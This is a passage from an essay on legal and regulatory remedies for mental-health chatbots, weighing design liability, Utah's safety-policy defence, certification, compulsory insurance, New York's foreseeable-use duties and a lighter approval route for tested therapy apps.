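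How much design liability changes what companies build depends on how often injured people can win. Suppose a better system for detecting crises costs $200,000 a year and prevents one serious injury a year, for which a court would award $1 million. If the family would win 30% of the time, the system saves the company an average of $300,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If causation is so hard to prove that the family would win only 10% of the time, the system saves $100,000, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it. If companies were liable only for misleading claims, the system would save nothing for a company that had made no claims about detecting crises.

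The reply is right about the law but still unproven in practice. Design liability also offers little protection against a chatbot that is merely useless. Someone who spends a year with an app that doesn't help has lost time and perhaps a chance of recovery, but will struggle to identify an injury. Advertising rules remain that person's main protection, and they don't apply to a company that made no promises.

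### Proposed remedies

Utah rewards companies for taking precautions by giving those that file a safety policy a defence to licensing charges. Filing costs the state little, but a company can write an excellent policy and follow it poorly. The defence also appeals only to companies that expect to be charged, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has little reason to file.

With certification, an independent body would do the checking. Coder's slides suggest the principle for it, "the requirements qualify the label," under which a company couldn't call its product mental health AI until it had met a standard for evidence and crisis handling. This would help buyers distinguish tested apps from those that merely have a soothing name. The certifier would need to retest products after important model changes, and it might be lenient with the companies that pay its fees. Certification also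 wouldn't cover silent companies, because they wouldn't apply.

Compulsory insurance would cover claims that a company can't pay. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as private regulators by charging careful customers less and refusing reckless ones. An insurer might, for example, give a discount to an app whose crisis detection had passed an audit. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), because insurers often find it easier to adjust the price or exclude a risk than to reduce it. Their scepticism seems justified for chatbots so far, as American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer would also have to guess what to charge a therapy app, because there are almost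 no court judgments to learn from.

Duties based on foreseeable use cover the companies that the other remedies miss. Hengesbach and Winters want the law to treat a chatbot like any other product, and compare it to a stove that hurts someone because its maker neglected safety. They also want mandatory safety testing, with published results. New York already imposes a duty based on foreseeable use on operators of systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, however the company advertises them. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. A company could refer users too often, with a chatbot that recites a hotline number whenever somebody mentions being sad, so regulators would have to look at unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones.

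Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association has suggested similar federal rules, including limits on addictive design, tracking and reporting of suicidal thoughts, and legal protection for employees who report bad practices. Protecting these employees could make enforcement more likely without hiring more investigators, and it would help most with facts that only insiders know, such as a skipped safety test.

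The remaining proposal is to give tested products a lighter route to market. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team complained that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. A lighter route would give companies a reason to run trials, which the Illinois ban does not. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bans on behalf of social workers, said that supporters were open to changes. But he called it "such a privileged position" to respond to the shortage of therapists by offering a bot to someone with serious problems. His objection is strongest for people who are suicidal or severely ill. A state could address much of it by limiting the lighter route to adults with mild or moderate symptoms and requiring human monitoring, the conditions under which the evidence is best. The foreseeable-use duties would still have to apply to all other chatbots,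 or companies could avoid the cost of testing by calling their products something other than therapy.
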